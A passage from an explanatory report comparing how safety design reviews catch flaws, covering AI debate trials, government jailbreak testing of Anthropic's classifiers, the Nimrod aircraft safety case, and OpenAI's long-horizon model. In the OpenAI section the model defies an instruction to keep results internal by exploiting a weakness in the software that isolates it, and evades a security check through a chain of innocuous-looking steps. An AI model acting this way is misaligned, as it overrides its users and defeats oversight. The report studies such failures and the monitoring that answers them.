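Researchers can also test a safety design by having people play the part of the AI. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question too hard for a person to settle alone, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that training the systems to win would also train them to be honest.

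Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, reported trials of debate in 2020. People who knew the answers to physics questions debated in front of judges who didn't, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer. At first, dishonest debaters did well by being vague and changing what they meant when challenged. The researchers then added cross-examination, which made it harder for debaters to avoid committing to a clear claim.

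Cross-examination didn't solve a second problem, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that this is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors and the judge doesn't understand it. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Only one of these claims is false. The honest debater must say which, and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. The judge can't side with whoever says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater could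 say that about any long and correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano found the problem before anyone had built a full system of this kind. If developers had built one first, they might have taken a long time to notice the problem, because a judge who accepts an obfuscated argument believes that the right side won. Theorists might have found it anyway, but the trials needed no trained models, so they could expose it early and with few resources.

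Repairing the design took much longer. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a version of debate in which an honest system can win without doing far more computation than solving the problem directly would need. Their 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addressed obfuscation more directly. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. In the example, it could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. If the claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The prover can challenge an estimate, but it doesn't know where the factor is either.

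The proof assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds if each step is slightly doubtful, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. The 2025 result is also mathematical, and doesn't show that systems trained this way would be honest. Five years after the review, the researchers had replaced a known flaw with a narrower condition that they still had to check.

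### Government testers and Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic runs classifiers on users' requests and its models' answers to block help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several versions of these classifiers. Anthropic described the work in September 2025, in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

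The testers had much better access than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. Anthropic gave them prototypes, versions with and without protection, details of the architecture, a record of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores for each attempt. They found several flaws, the most serious of which was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that got many kinds of forbidden request past the classifiers. Anthropic says it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one approach. The water company's command filter needs the same kind of fix.

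Outsiders might well have found a universal jailbreak after Opus 4 launched. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question in the test. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version in February 2025, somebody succeeded within days. Determined attackers would have had the same opportunity after the launch, but they would not have told Anthropic what they found.

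The account comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to describe a flaw it had already dealt with. It omits the attack, for good reasons, and doesn't measure how much stronger the new structure was. The testers also attacked working prototypes, so their success is better evidence for testing safeguards early than for reviewing a written plan.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct in a compartment beside the wing.

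Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Nimrods had by then been flying for more than thirty years. A second company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to identify dangers such as fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the risk of fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

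In his review of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence at the meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports. The ministry's own team managed the project poorly and accepted the outcome. People in all three organisations assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. Boeing's rating of MCAS also rested on an assumption that engineers had not tested properly.

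Haddon-Cave knew where the fire had started, so the danger looked more obvious to him than it would have to an analyst with a long list of hazards. The open hazards and unread reports are stronger evidence, because anybody could have noticed them in 2004 without knowing that an aircraft would crash. Another warning came that year, when a hot-air duct burst on a different Nimrod.

The safety case came too late to be a design review. Engineers had hurriedly added the air-to-air refuelling system in 1982, during the Falklands War, and that would have been the best time to ask where spilled fuel could go. Reviewers could have found the danger on paper, because a drawing of the compartment shows fuel pipes near a source of heat. STPA's control diagram would not have helped much, since it doesn't show where parts are physically located.

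After the inquiry, the government set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. At the water company, the easiest precaution would be for the board to ask each reviewer how many findings are still open and which documents they have read.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a model had revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's usual evaluations had not captured. OpenAI had run those evaluations before letting employees use the model, which was trained to work alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

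Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a user told it to share its results only inside the company, but the rules of the public competition it was working on called for publishing them. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software that isolated it, then published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the posting, but other competitors had already seen the new technique and used it. In another case, the model got around a security check by taking a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

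Both failures resemble flaws that reviewers could look for on paper by asking what the agent does when two instructions conflict, and whether a safeguard that examines one action at a time would detect a harmful sequence. The water company's reviewers raised the second question when they imagined an agent that splits a dangerous job into small commands, but they could not have known how often a model would do this. OpenAI describes evaluations and doesn't mention a separate review of the safeguards' design, so the case is stronger evidence about the limits of testing than about what a design review would have missed.

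OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged every missed case to be low severity. One was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which another rater might have considered more serious. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

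OpenAI presents this as a success for gradual release because it noticed the problem while few people were using the model. That is fair, since a wider release would have been worse. But the published result could not be recalled, and an agent controlling pumps could do something irreversible on its first day.

More serious problems followed that summer, when an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal security tests. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, have people attack them, and expand monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time.

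A design review might have proposed several of the changes. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, reduced permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. F2 also arose from a shared service. The new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The two steps together could take an hour, about as long as the earlier model needed to get out.

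OpenAI acknowledged that the repairs brought significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Most of that extra computing would have been necessary whenever OpenAI introduced the monitoring. The delays are better evidence for an early review, since OpenAI had to move work already under way into safer environments. However, nobody has published an estimate of what the same changes would have cost at the start.

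eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the company considers the original, written largely in 2023, out of date for systems that can hack on their own. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers should need a safety case before they continue a frontier training run, while the run can still be stopped. A safety case did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod aircraft, so the value of the rule would depend on who reads the case and whether they can reject it.

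### Comparing the cases

Only the TLS 1.3 analysis was purely a review of a plan. The other reviews examined a mixture of documents, prototypes and working systems, so it helps to ask which gaps the documents alone could have revealed.

| Case | What people examined | Could they have found the gap on paper? |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | A draft specification | Yes, and they did |
| Private Processing | Design documents, code and running systems | Yes for the source of the keys, but not for checks that were missing only from the code |
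| Debate | A written procedure that people acted out | Possibly, but the trials made it much easier to notice |
| Anthropic's safeguards | Prototypes | Perhaps the general weakness, but not whether an attack would work |
| Nimrod | Documents and aircraft in service | Yes, from the position of the pipes |
| OpenAI's model | Test results, then internal use | Yes for safeguards that check single actions, but not for how persistent the model would be |

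The successful reviewers generally had a precise statement of what the system should do. The TLS specification lists eight security properties, and Meta gave NCC Group seven assurances to check. It is much easier to show that a design breaks a specific promise, such as "Meta cannot single out one user", than to show that an aircraft is not "safe".

The reviewers of TLS and Meta's service also dealt with owners who were able and willing to change the design. The TLS working group was still writing its standard, and Meta had not launched its service. The ministry, by contrast, was already flying its fleet and had accepted the safety case as complete.

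Six cases can't show that these conditions cause a review to succeed. Private Processing met both, with two experienced firms and good access, yet there is a credible claim that both missed a serious flaw. Other people found that flaw because they used a different method, which supports paying for a second review of a different kind. The water company could have one team work through the data flows and another act out a night shift with the operators.

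### Which reviews become public

Public cases give a distorted picture of how well reviews work, because the owner of the reviewed system usually decides whether to publish the review. Trail of Bits' report is public at Meta's request. Anthropic wrote the account of its own safeguards after changing them. A company that ignores an embarrassing review has a strong reason to keep it private.

Failed reviews tend to become public only after an accident. The Nimrod's safety case would probably never have been examined publicly if the aircraft had not crashed. Until someone triggers a missed flaw, the review that missed it looks the same as a review of a sound design.

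Suppose 100 companies commission reviews. In 20 cases the reviewers find a serious gap and the company repairs it, in another 20 they miss one, and the other 60 designs have no serious gap. If half of the companies that repaired a gap publish the result, and accidents expose one in ten of the missed gaps, the public will hear of ten successes and two failures. Reviews will seem to succeed five times as often as they fail, although the true numbers are equal. With different assumptions, reviews could instead seem to fail more often than they succeed, since a fatal accident attracts more attention than a flaw repaired before launch.

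The water company could avoid adding to this problem by deciding what to publish before it knows the result. It could announce the review when it begins, name the reviewers, and promise to publish the number of findings at each severity level and how many remain open. It could do this without revealing where the hospital's main valve is. If the company then published nothing more, the hospital would at least know that a review existed and could ask to see it.
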